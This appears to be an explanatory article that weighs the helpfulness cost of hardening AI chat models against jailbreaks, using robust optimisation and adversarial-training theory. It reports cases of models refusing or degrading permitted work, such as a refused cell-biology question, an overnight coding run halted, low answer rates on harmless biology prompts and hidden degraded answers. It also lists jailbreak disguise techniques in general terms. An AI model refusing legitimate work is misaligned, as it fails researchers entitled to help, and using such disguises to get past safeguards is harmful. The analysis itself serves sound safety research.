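# Does hardening an AI model against jailbreaks make it less helpful to ordinary users, and how can the cost be measured?

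## What hardening is and what it might cost

Companies that offer AI chat models try to make them withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for building weapons, and some users try to get that help anyway. Hardening is any change to a model, or to the software around it, that is meant to make those attempts fail more often. It targets a small number of people, but it may also make the model less helpful to everyone else, because they use the same system.

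Suppose three people ask a chat model about the same snake venom. A student wants to know how it lowers blood pressure. A biologist in a hospital laboratory needs to know what level in a patient's blood is dangerous and how long the venom stays detectable. A would-be poisoner wants the same information as the biologist and is willing to pose as the student. The model usually has no proof of who wrote each question.

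Requests like the biologist's are dual-use, meaning the answer would serve both legitimate and malicious users. The venom example is real and comes from *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, handles biology. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated venom components that make blood pressure crash. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) names the two mistakes a system can make when it cannot tell who is asking: over-refusal, such as turning away the biologist, and under-refusal, such as answering the poisoner.

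The hospital biologist also has a real counterpart. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples. Laboratories use it to remove the patient's DNA when they are looking for a microbe's. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and all four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered. Quick marked two of the answers at 85%. A single question can't show how often such refusals happen, but this one is an example of what people complain about.

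### How models learn to refuse, and how people get round it

A chat model begins as a system that predicts text and will continue a dangerous document as readily as a harmless one. It learns to refuse in later training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this training. In a supervised stage, the developers give a model a prompt together with the written safety policy and record its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the prompts, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grading model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In refusal training, the score depends on whether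 the model correctly complied or refused.

That makes a lot hang on wording. OpenAI's o3, a model trained this way, supplied full figures for a fireworks firing circuit when the request read like an engineering exercise. It flatly refused a request for the same figures that sounded more like someone wanting to set something off. For GPT-5 the company changed the score to

*r = h × s*

where *h* is the helpfulness of the reply and *s* its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A reply with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 earns 0.45, less than a fully safe reply with helpfulness 0.6. A general explanation can therefore outscore both a risky recipe and a bare refusal. Helpfulness has to be in there somewhere because, as OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* puts it in a plain-language summary of the work, a model "can be safe if it refuses everything".

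A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should withhold. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of jailbreaks and defences, defines this formally. If *P* is a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and *T* is the attacker's method of disguising it, the jailbreak works when the model's reply to *T(P)* delivers what *P* asked for. The reply is checked against the original request because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions disguises such as very long prompts, odd capitalisation, ciphers, role-play, and writing "water" in place of a nerve agent's name. Other attackers steer a conversation towards the forbidden material over many turns. Most of the methods listed in *SoK* need only ordinary access to the model.

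To find such weaknesses early, developers use red teams, people who attack a system on the developer's behalf. Anthropic, for example, invited outsiders to make a guarded version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that worked on all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. In a public trial of a later version in February 2025, with eight questions, four people got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Red teams also need someone who can judge whether an answer is dangerous. Few people are both experienced attackers and biologists, so OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes pairing the two.

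### Two routes to hardening

One way to harden a model is to change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its replies. The standard method is adversarial training. The developer searches for prompts that jailbreak the current model, trains the model to withstand them, and repeats the process with the new version. Developers usually train on ordinary requests as well, because otherwise the model might just learn to refuse everything.

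The other approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests or replies. To build its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content. Recipes for mustard were allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas were not. Claude then generated many examples of each kind. The developers translated some, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results, along with harmless queries to reduce false alarms. When a classifier flags something, the system can block the reply or send the request to a less capable model as a fallback. The developer also has to choose how readily the classifier flags content. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, and calls this band a safety margin.

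Xu and colleagues' review also covers safety instructions in the system prompt (text a developer puts before every conversation) and defences that intervene while the model generates its reply. But most of the argument about whether hardening reduces helpfulness concerns weights and classifiers, and there are good reasons to expect these two to affect helpfulness differently.

A change to the weights can affect any reply, including replies on subjects unrelated to weapons. If it makes the model slightly worse at tax questions, no error message appears. A classifier that flags nothing leaves the reply unchanged. Anthropic relies on this point in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its June 2026 announcement of one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that passed flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and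 for those sessions the company describes Fable 5's performance as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted.

When a classifier does fire, though, the user loses the better model's whole answer, whereas a well-trained model might have given the harmless part. Xu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires a lot of computing and good data up front for each model, but then adds very little computing to each reply. Filters add computing to every request, but they are easier to correct. By August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. So a good part of the original loss in helpfulness came from an imprecise classifier and was avoidable.

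### Defining the cost

Average helpfulness is the expected value of a system's responses over the requests that its legitimate users actually send. If *h* scores how useful a response is, the helpfulness cost of hardening is

*C = E[h(unhardened)] − E[h(hardened)]*

where *E* stands for the average over those requests, the same requests for both versions. The poisoner's questions are not in the average, so refusing him costs nothing. The biologist's questions are in it, even when they match his word for word.

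Suppose the unhardened system scores 0.8 on each of 1,000 legitimate requests. The hardened system flags 20 of them, refuses 5 (score 0) and passes 15 to a weaker model whose answers score 0.6. The refusals lose 5 × 0.8 = 4 points and the fallbacks lose 15 × 0.2 = 3. Averaged over all 1,000 requests, the loss is 0.007, which is *C*. If hardening improved the answers overall, *C* would be negative.

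The formula compares two versions of one system with everything else held equal, which is hard to arrange. The saponin test doesn't meet this condition, because Opus 5.5 differs from DeepSeek's model in nearly every way and from Opus 5 in more than its safeguards. Yuan and colleagues came closer when they compared two kinds of safety training, for which they built two models with the same architecture, the same pretraining data and otherwise the same later training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, but acknowledged that those two differ in many other ways.

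Fable and Mythos are the closest to such a pair on the market, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they were still the same underlying model in November. The match isn't perfect, because Mythos keeps some safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the commentator paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is the kind of loss *C* is meant to measure, but it was measured on a set of difficult coding tasks. Calculating *C* from it would also require knowing how often ordinary users send similar requests, which would have to be estimated separately.

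Users might not have had access to the unhardened version at all. Anthropic said its alternative to launching Fable 5 with very broad biology blocks was to delay the release by weeks or months. *C* can therefore be positive even when users are better off than they would have been without the release.

### What goes into it

Refusals are the most visible way hardening can make a model less helpful, and the harm they do depends on what they interrupt. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher describes leaving Codex, the company's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline. It stopped partway with a notice about biological research. In a count of refused messages, this would be a single refusal, even though the researcher lost a night's work.

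With a fallback model, the user still gets an answer, and the loss is the difference in quality between the two models. That difference may be close to nothing for a question about a lab result, but for the hardest problems it may be the whole reason the user chose the better model.

Answers can also get worse without any refusal or notice. At its launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately degraded responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report in the newsletter The Batch. Within days, Anthropic apologised for safeguards that users could not see. In its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the company said that invisible safeguards had let it ship quickly with few false positives, called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised visible fallbacks. Hardening a model's weights could have a similar effect by accident, and counting refusals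 would not detect it.

The last part of the cost is delay and computing expense. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, whether or not they flagged anything. To include delay and expense in *h*, an evaluator has to decide how much helpfulness a second of waiting or a cent is worth. The alternative is to report them separately.

### Worst cases, averages and groups

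Developers judge hardening by its worst case, because even if a thousand ways to disguise a harmful request fail, an attacker needs only one that works and may share it with others. The helpfulness cost is an average over requests that mostly look nothing like an attack. By definition, neither measure depends on the other, so if protecting the worst case does lower average helpfulness, the reason must lie in how models and classifiers work.

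An overall average can also hide a large loss for a few people. If all 20 flagged requests in the invented example came from biologists, who sent 40 of the 1,000 requests, their average would fall by 7/40, or 0.175. That is 25 times the overall drop, and everyone else would lose nothing. The losses were similarly concentrated when Fable 5 launched. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard, but most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, and in August Anthropic still described Fable as not "usable for professional biology research and drug development".

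Measuring the loss for one group means deciding what that group should be able to get. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 542 biology prompts, maintained by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that sorts requests into material to restrict, material for verified researchers and material for everyone. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and that the mistaken refusals were concentrated on topics close to the dangerous ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) later found an exception. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November, when the figure jumped to about 57%, so a group's loss can evidently change a good deal after a model's release.

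Whether hardening makes a model less helpful involves three questions: whether a cost is unavoidable, whether existing systems have one, and how large it is, both for users as a whole and for the groups most exposed to it. Measurements alone cannot show that a cost is unavoidable, since a better method might remove whatever cost today's methods have. Showing that takes a proof, along with some reason to think that its assumptions hold for language models. Two bodies of theory might supply one. Adversarial machine learning studies models under deliberate attack. Robust optimisation, which is older, studies decisions that have to hold up when the data turn out badly, and researchers in that field call what is given up for such protection the "price of robustness".

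## What the price of robustness means in optimisation

Robust optimisation grew up around linear programmes. In a linear programme, someone picks a set of quantities to make a total as large as possible without breaking certain limits, and both the total and the limits are simple weighted sums. Take a shipper loading a cargo. Good *j* is worth *cⱼ* per crate and weighs *aⱼ* per crate, and the shipper has to choose *xⱼ*, the number of crates of it to load:

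maximise *c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ*

subject to *a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b*

Here *b* is the most the ship can carry. The second line is a constraint, and the weights *aⱼ* are its coefficients. Industrial problems can have hundreds of constraints.

The best solution usually leaves no slack in some of its constraints, because slack would not improve the result. Small errors in the coefficients, which tend to be measurements or forecasts, can therefore make the solution break those constraints. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives the example of PILOT4, a linear programme with 1,000 variables from the well-known NETLIB library. One of its constraints contains coefficients such as 717.562256, which nobody is likely to know that precisely. If the true values differ from the listed ones by as little as 0.1%, the solution can miss the limit by 450% in the worst case.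 When the researchers drew the errors at random, the solution still broke the constraint half the time, and the average violation was 125%.

### Full and partial protection

Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, proposed a strict remedy: a solution must satisfy the constraints for every value the data might take. The collection of cases it has to withstand is the uncertainty set. Suppose each weight *aⱼ* could be off by up to *dⱼ* in either direction. At worst, every crate is as heavy as it could possibly be, so the shipper needs

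*(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ) + (d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ|) ≤ b*

The second bracket is capacity held back in case of errors. (The vertical bars drop any minus sign, which matters in problems where a quantity can be negative.)

This is a lot of capacity to hold back for something that hardly ever happens. Out of 200 uncertain weights, some will turn out high and others low. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore introduced a number Γ (the Greek capital gamma) that caps how many coefficients in a constraint may go wrong at once. Their protected constraint is

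*(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ) + max_S Σ_{j in S} dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b*

where *S* can be any group of Γ uncertain coefficients, and the maximum picks out the group whose errors would do the most damage. Say a cargo has four items whose weights could be off by 5, 3, 2 and 2 tonnes. Soyster's method holds back all 12 tonnes. With Γ = 2, the shipper holds back 5 + 3 = 8. With Γ = 0 the shipper holds back nothing, which is the original problem again.

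The method comes with two guarantees. If no more than Γ coefficients go wrong, the constraint holds for certain, whichever ones they are. If more of them go wrong, it will probably still hold, because some errors will cancel others. When *n* coefficients are uncertain and their errors are independent and symmetric (as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount), the probability of a violation is at most

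*exp(−Γ²/2n)*

The proof writes each error as a fraction *η* of its largest possible size, so *η* lies between −1 and 1. Bertsimas and Sim first show that the constraint can fail only if a weighted sum of the *η*s, with no weight above 1, reaches Γ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average of *exp(θ × sum)* divided by *exp(θΓ)*, for any positive number *θ*. Because the errors are independent, this average is a product of *n* averages, one for each error. Because each error is symmetric, the odd powers in the series for its average cancel, and the remaining terms sum to at most *exp(θ²/2)*. Multiplying the *n* factors and dividing by *exp(θΓ)* gives *exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ)*, and setting *θ* = Γ/*n* gives the bound.

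Since the exponent depends on Γ²/*n*, the Γ needed for a given level of safety grows only with the square root of *n*. Partial protection is therefore useful mainly when many separate things could go wrong. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound and use it to calculate the Γ that keeps the probability of violation below 1%. With 5 uncertain coefficients, the planner has to protect against all 5. With 200, protecting against 33.9 (17%) is enough, and with 2,000, protecting against 105 (about 5%) is enough.

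### What protection costs in three problems

The price of robustness is the value given up to get this protection when the data take their expected values. Bertsimas and Sim calculated it for a knapsack problem, in which each item of cargo is either loaded or left behind. The 200 items had expected weights between 20 and 29 and values between 16 and 77. The total weight limit was 4,000, and each item's weight could be off by 10%.

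The best cargo was worth 5,592 without protection and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. Full protection has the same effect as lowering the weight limit from 4,000 to 4,000/1.1, or about 3,636, which is 9% less capacity. The value falls by less than 9% because the shipper leaves behind the items worth least for their weight.

Partial protection sacrificed much less value. At Γ = 36.8, the best cargo was worth 5,506, only 1.54% less than without protection, and the probability of overloading was at most 0.57% by the sharper bound. The simple formula gives exp(−36.8²/400), or about 3.4%, for the same cargo. Raising Γ to 59.4 cut the sharper bound to about 1 in 55,000 and increased the loss in value to 2.43%.

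PILOT4 gave a quite different result. Bertsimas and Sim assumed errors of up to 2% in its suspiciously precise coefficients, and full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Accepting a 2.28% chance of violation reduced that loss only to 6.90%, and accepting a 50% chance reduced it only to 3.68%. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, and 21 constraints have just one, so the errors have little chance to cancel. Protecting against most of them therefore worsens the objective almost as much as protecting against all of them.

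Both problems give a single figure for the loss. A third example, which Bertsimas and Sim took from earlier work by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, shows more directly how the average trades off against the worst case. An investor divides money among 150 stocks, and the stocks with higher expected returns are also riskier. Bertsimas and Sim chose portfolios at different values of Γ and ran 10,000 simulations in which each stock's return was independently set to either the top or the bottom of its range. A return of 1.200 means that one dollar became $1.20.

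| Γ | Average return | Lowest return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.911 | 1.489 |
| 10 | 1.178 | 1.108 | 1.262 |
| 20 | 1.168 | 1.125 | 1.223 |
| 45 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 1.174 |

At Γ = 0 all the money goes into the stock with the highest expected return, while at Γ = 20 it is spread over all 150 stocks. In these simulations, that change lowers the average return by 3.2 cents per dollar but turns the lowest outcome from a loss of 8.9 cents into a gain of 12.5. Going from 20 to 45 lowers the average by another 1.8 cents and raises the minimum by only a fifth of a cent. Past a certain point, then, more protection can reduce the average return considerably while barely improving the lowest outcome, at least when the stocks move independently.

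### Why the price cannot be negative

In all three problems protection cost something. It can never do the opposite, and the proof takes two lines:

1. The expected data belong to the uncertainty set, so every solution that is safe for the whole set is also allowed in the unprotected problem.
2. The best safe solution is therefore one of the choices open to the unprotected planner, whose best choice must be at least as good.

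By the same reasoning, enlarging the uncertainty set can only rule out solutions, so the price of robustness rises or stays the same. It can stay at zero even under full protection. If the ship in the knapsack problem could carry 6,400, all 200 items would fit even if each weighed 29 and turned out 10% heavier.

This argument proves something close to the claim that a safer AI model must be a worse one, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook. People sometimes apply it to AI as though it proved the full claim.

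The price of robustness must compare the robust and non-robust solutions on the same objective, calculated with the same data. It uses the expected data, which may not match what actually happens. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) illustrate this in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* with ten assets and 300 months of market returns. They compared portfolios that were exactly optimal for the historical returns with portfolios from three robust methods. The exact portfolios necessarily did best on the original returns. But when the researchers randomly changed every return by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the exact portfolio every time.

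This matters for any method that learns from data. The same survey reports that fitting a lasso, a widely used form of regression that penalises large coefficients, is equivalent to solving a robust problem in which the input data may be slightly wrong. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers, are robust in a similar way, and researchers have used this to prove that they learn reliably as the data grow. The two-line argument still holds for such methods, but it applies only to the fit to the training data. Robustness never improves that fit, though predictions on new data may still get better. Users of a language model send new requests, so the average that matters to them is over new data.

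The other condition is that the unprotected solution is the best one available. Suppose the shipper had been loading by rule of thumb and carrying cargoes worth 5,400. Solving the protected problem at Γ = 36.8 then gives a cargo worth 5,506, which is both safer and more valuable, so the measured price is −106. This is consistent with the theory because 5,400 was never the optimum.

A poor choice of protected solution can instead make the price of robustness look too high. Several solutions can tie for the best worst case but differ a good deal in ordinary cases, and a method that looks only at the worst case may return one that does worse in the ordinary ones. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* describes how to find solutions that cannot be improved in one case without doing worse in another. The method needs little extra computation, and the paper reports potential gains in portfolio,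 inventory and project-management problems. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) extends the idea to decisions taken in two stages. In its facility-location experiments, solutions of this kind did significantly better outside the worst case. So even in optimisation, where the problem can be written down exactly, part of a measured price may come from a careless choice among equally safe solutions.

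A trained language model is far from meeting either condition. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to improve its score on a set of examples, and it stops when the developer chooses. Nobody knows what the best possible weights would be, and the training score is only a proxy for average helpfulness. Further training to resist jailbreaks could therefore leave ordinary answers no worse, or even improve them. The two-line argument can't explain why image classifiers tend to lose accuracy in adversarial training.

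Classifiers placed around a model are no closer to an optimum, as Anthropic's rewrite of Fable 5's biology classifier showed. If the new version stops as many dangerous requests as the old one, the fallbacks it removed were never part of the price of robustness.

### When an attacker chooses the errors

In the knapsack problem, protecting the solution with little loss of value depends on the errors being independent and symmetric. Bertsimas and Sim attribute the errors to nature and assume that only some coefficients change for the worse, but an attacker has no reason to conform to these assumptions.

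A saboteur who can tamper with every item could overload the ship. At Γ = 36.8 the shipper holds back at most 107 units, since no weight can be off by more than 2.9. A full hold therefore carries about 3,900 units at the expected weights. If the saboteur makes everything 10% heavier, the cargo weighs roughly 4,280, which is 7% over the limit. The 0.57% chance of overloading doesn't apply here, because it assumes the weights vary by chance. Only full protection is safe, and it lowers the cargo's value by 5.5%.

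The portfolio does even worse. Spread over all 150 stocks, it never returned less than 1.125 in the simulations, but the formulas for the stocks imply that it would return about 1.014 if they all hit the bottom of their ranges together. The supposedly overcautious choice at Γ = 45, with everything in the single safest stock, cannot return less than 1.127. The last step up in Γ therefore raises the lowest return by a fifth of a cent per dollar invested when errors are independent, and by more than 11 cents when they are coordinated.

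Bertsimas and Sim also model correlated data, where a few independent sources of uncertainty, such as the general state of the market, each affect many coefficients. The bound then depends on the number of sources instead of the number of coefficients. With 200 coefficients but only five sources, the planner again has to protect against all five to keep the risk below 1%. An attacker who sets every error acts like a single source that always pushes in the harmful direction.

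Ben-Tal and colleagues ask why the true values should all differ from the listed ones in the "most dangerous" way. That is a fair objection to full protection against measurement errors, but a person writing a jailbreak is looking for the most dangerous way. They choose the role-play, the cipher and the order of the questions to work together, and try again when they don't.

The guarantee that involves no probabilities still holds against an attacker who can tamper with at most Γ coefficients, because the constraint is met whichever ones they choose. Γ then stands for a limit on what the attacker can do. The shipper might justify Γ = 10 on the grounds that a saboteur would have time to reach only ten crates. A developer would need a similar reason to think that certain jailbreaks are out of an attacker's reach, or else believable probabilities for who attacks and how, which Bayesian models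 of attackers are meant to provide.

Even a correct probability of failure may be the wrong kind of assurance when outcomes can't be averaged over many cases. Ben-Tal and colleagues contrast a call centre, where a small failure rate means that a small share of many customers will be dissatisfied, with a pension, where each person has only one chance. Over-refusal resembles the call centre, so a developer can reasonably accept one mistaken refusal in a thousand. A jailbreak that yields a working weapon recipe is closer to the pension, because there may be no long run over which to average out the harm.

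### What carries over to language models

To apply the theory to hardening, we choose the whole system, meaning the model's weights and any classifiers around it, to maximise average helpfulness. The constraint is that the system withholds the harmful help for every jailbreak in some uncertainty set. By the two-line argument, the most helpful system that meets this constraint is no more helpful than the most helpful system without it. Hardening may therefore cause a loss of helpfulness that no method can remove, and for the best possible systems that loss cannot shrink as the set grows.

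The developer has some control over the price of robustness because it chooses the set. The set might cover requests for help with biological weapons but leave out fireworks, or cover disguises that take an hour to devise but leave out those that take a month. Each exclusion gives up some protection. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the planner is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the set, so there is no guarantee against a jailbreak that nobody thought to include.

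The theory doesn't determine how large the loss is. PILOT4 lost 7.11% under full protection when its coefficients could be off by 2%. With errors of 0.1%, Ben-Tal and colleagues found a loss below 1% for every NETLIB problem they examined, including PILOT4. The underlying study, *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000), covered 90 problems, and the researchers were surprised to find that robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality". Researchers can calculate such figures for a linear programme because its values, weights and possible errors are all given as numbers. But they can't list every jailbreak or write average helpfulness as a formula in a model's weights, so figures such as 1.54% or 7.11% can't be used to estimate how much helpfulness a chatbot's users lose through hardening.

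The price of robustness also depends on when the planner makes each decision. In the problems so far, the planner decides everything before learning the true data, but often some decisions can wait. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) separate the size of a plant's equipment, which engineers must fix in advance, from settings such as a reactor's temperature, which operators can change once they see how the plant behaves. A design that allows for these later adjustments can be less conservative.

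The savings can be large. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, an earlier version of their survey, describe a warehouse supplied by three factories over 24 periods with uncertain demand. When demand could differ from the forecast by 2.5%, fixing all orders in advance cost 4.3% more than ordering with perfect foresight. Letting each order depend on the demand seen so far reduced the extra cost to 0.3%. When demand could differ by 5%, no plan fixed in advance could satisfy the constraints, while the adjustable plan cost 0.6% extra.

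Hardened systems can adjust too. A developer fixes the model's weights before any request arrives, but a classifier can respond to each request. This is a reason to expect that protection of this kind will hinder ordinary users less than one cautious policy for everybody. However, it helps only to the extent that the request reveals the user's purpose. The warehouse manager knows the actual demand before placing the next order, but the hospital biologist and the poisoner may send a classifier the same words.

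## The trade-off between accuracy and robustness in machine learning

Adversarial machine learning developed largely around image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled photographs to recognise what new ones show. An attacker can change a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and still make a good classifier give a confident wrong answer. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

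The usual defence, adversarial training, is a form of robust optimisation. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the classifier's weights and *L* the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gets the image wrong. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

*min_θ E[ max_{δ in Δ} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]*

where *δ* is a change to the image and Δ, the uncertainty set, contains every change the attacker may make. Often Δ lets each pixel value move by at most a small amount *ε*, such as 8/255 of the full range. The training program alternates between the two parts of the formula. It moves the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

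Researchers report both standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it gets right under any change the attacker is allowed to make. In practice, they measure robust accuracy against the best available attack program. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports both scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, standard accuracy was 92.20% and robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 was zero. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy to 79.57% and raised robust accuracy to 41.93%. Training on half altered and half unaltered images brought standard accuracy back up to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

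A loss of nearly 13 points might only reflect a poor training method. The two-line argument from optimisation can't settle this, because it compares only the best possible solutions and allows the drop in accuracy to be zero. Tsipras and colleagues therefore constructed a problem in which every possible classifier must sacrifice some accuracy or some robustness, however much data it learns from.

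### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Each example in their problem belongs to one of two classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1, with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature, which equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. It also receives *n* weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is small.

If *p* = 0.95, *n* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

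Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2*η*, or 0.06. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change this small barely affects it. But the attacker can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, its mean in the other class, so the averaging classifier is now wrong 99.9% of the time.

The theorem covers all classifiers, not just this one. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − *d*, then robust accuracy is at most

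*d × p/(1 − p)*

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.01, this is 0.01 × 19, or 19%. So any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples withstands the attack at most 19% of the time.

It holds because of what happens when the features conflict, meaning that the strong feature points to one class and the weak features follow the pattern of the other:

1. Without an attack, the weak features always follow the correct class's pattern. A conflict therefore arises only when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time.
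2. In those conflicts, following the strong feature is a mistake. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of all examples, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 0.01/0.05, or 20%, of conflicts.
3. Under attack, the weak features follow the wrong class's pattern. Conflicts now arise whenever the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time, and following it would be correct.
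4. Conflicts look the same with and without an attack, so the classifier can't treat them differently. It still follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time, and gets 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of examples right.

This leaves the 5% of attacked examples in which all the features point the wrong way. A classifier could get those right by going against the features, but it would then do the same on the 95% of ordinary examples whose features agree, and get them wrong. To include this case, let *A* be the share of agreeing examples on which the classifier goes against the features, and *B* the share of conflicts in which it follows the strong one. Its standard error is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*, and its robust accuracy is (1 − *p*)*A* + *pB*. Multiplying the standard error by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives *p*²*A*/(1 − *p*) + *pB*. Since *p* is at least one half, this product is at least as large as the robust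 accuracy, which proves the bound.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, and the bound allows no higher robust accuracy at *d* = 0.05. Robustness in this problem therefore lowers standard accuracy by about 5 points. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training leads a simple linear classifier to use only the strong feature, while ordinary training gives it over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

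Something similar happens with real images. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the digit, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is the best-known version of this idea. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that the conflict is caused by features that predict well but break under small changes. But classifiers may use fragile features without needing them. The only sturdy feature in the constructed problem is right 95% of the time, whereas photographs might contain sturdy features accurate enough to replace the fragile ones.

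### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the failures of a classifier under attack into two parts:

*robust error = natural error + boundary error*

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed alteration could make it get wrong, because they are close to the point where its answer changes. The equation is true of every classifier and doesn't itself imply a trade-off, since both errors could be zero.

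Natural error and robust error can't both be zero if the correct label changes too often. In an example from the same paper, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width *ε*. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is useless but more robust, because its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

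TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this equation, adds two terms. One rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the other penalises the classifier if its output changes when the image is altered. A weight, 1/*λ*, sets how much the second term counts. The table shows accuracy for three values of this weight on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

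| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, standard | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. On the easier digits, standard accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range. The size of the trade-off depends on the task, and a developer may have to give up a lot of standard accuracy for the last gains in robustness.

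### Are real images like the constructed problems?

In both constructed problems, the two classes touch or overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is also true of four real image collections. For every training image in CIFAR-10, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the pixel that differs most. The closest pair was 0.212 apart, and attacks on CIFAR-10 usually change each pixel by no more than 0.031. The other three collections also had wide gaps after the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

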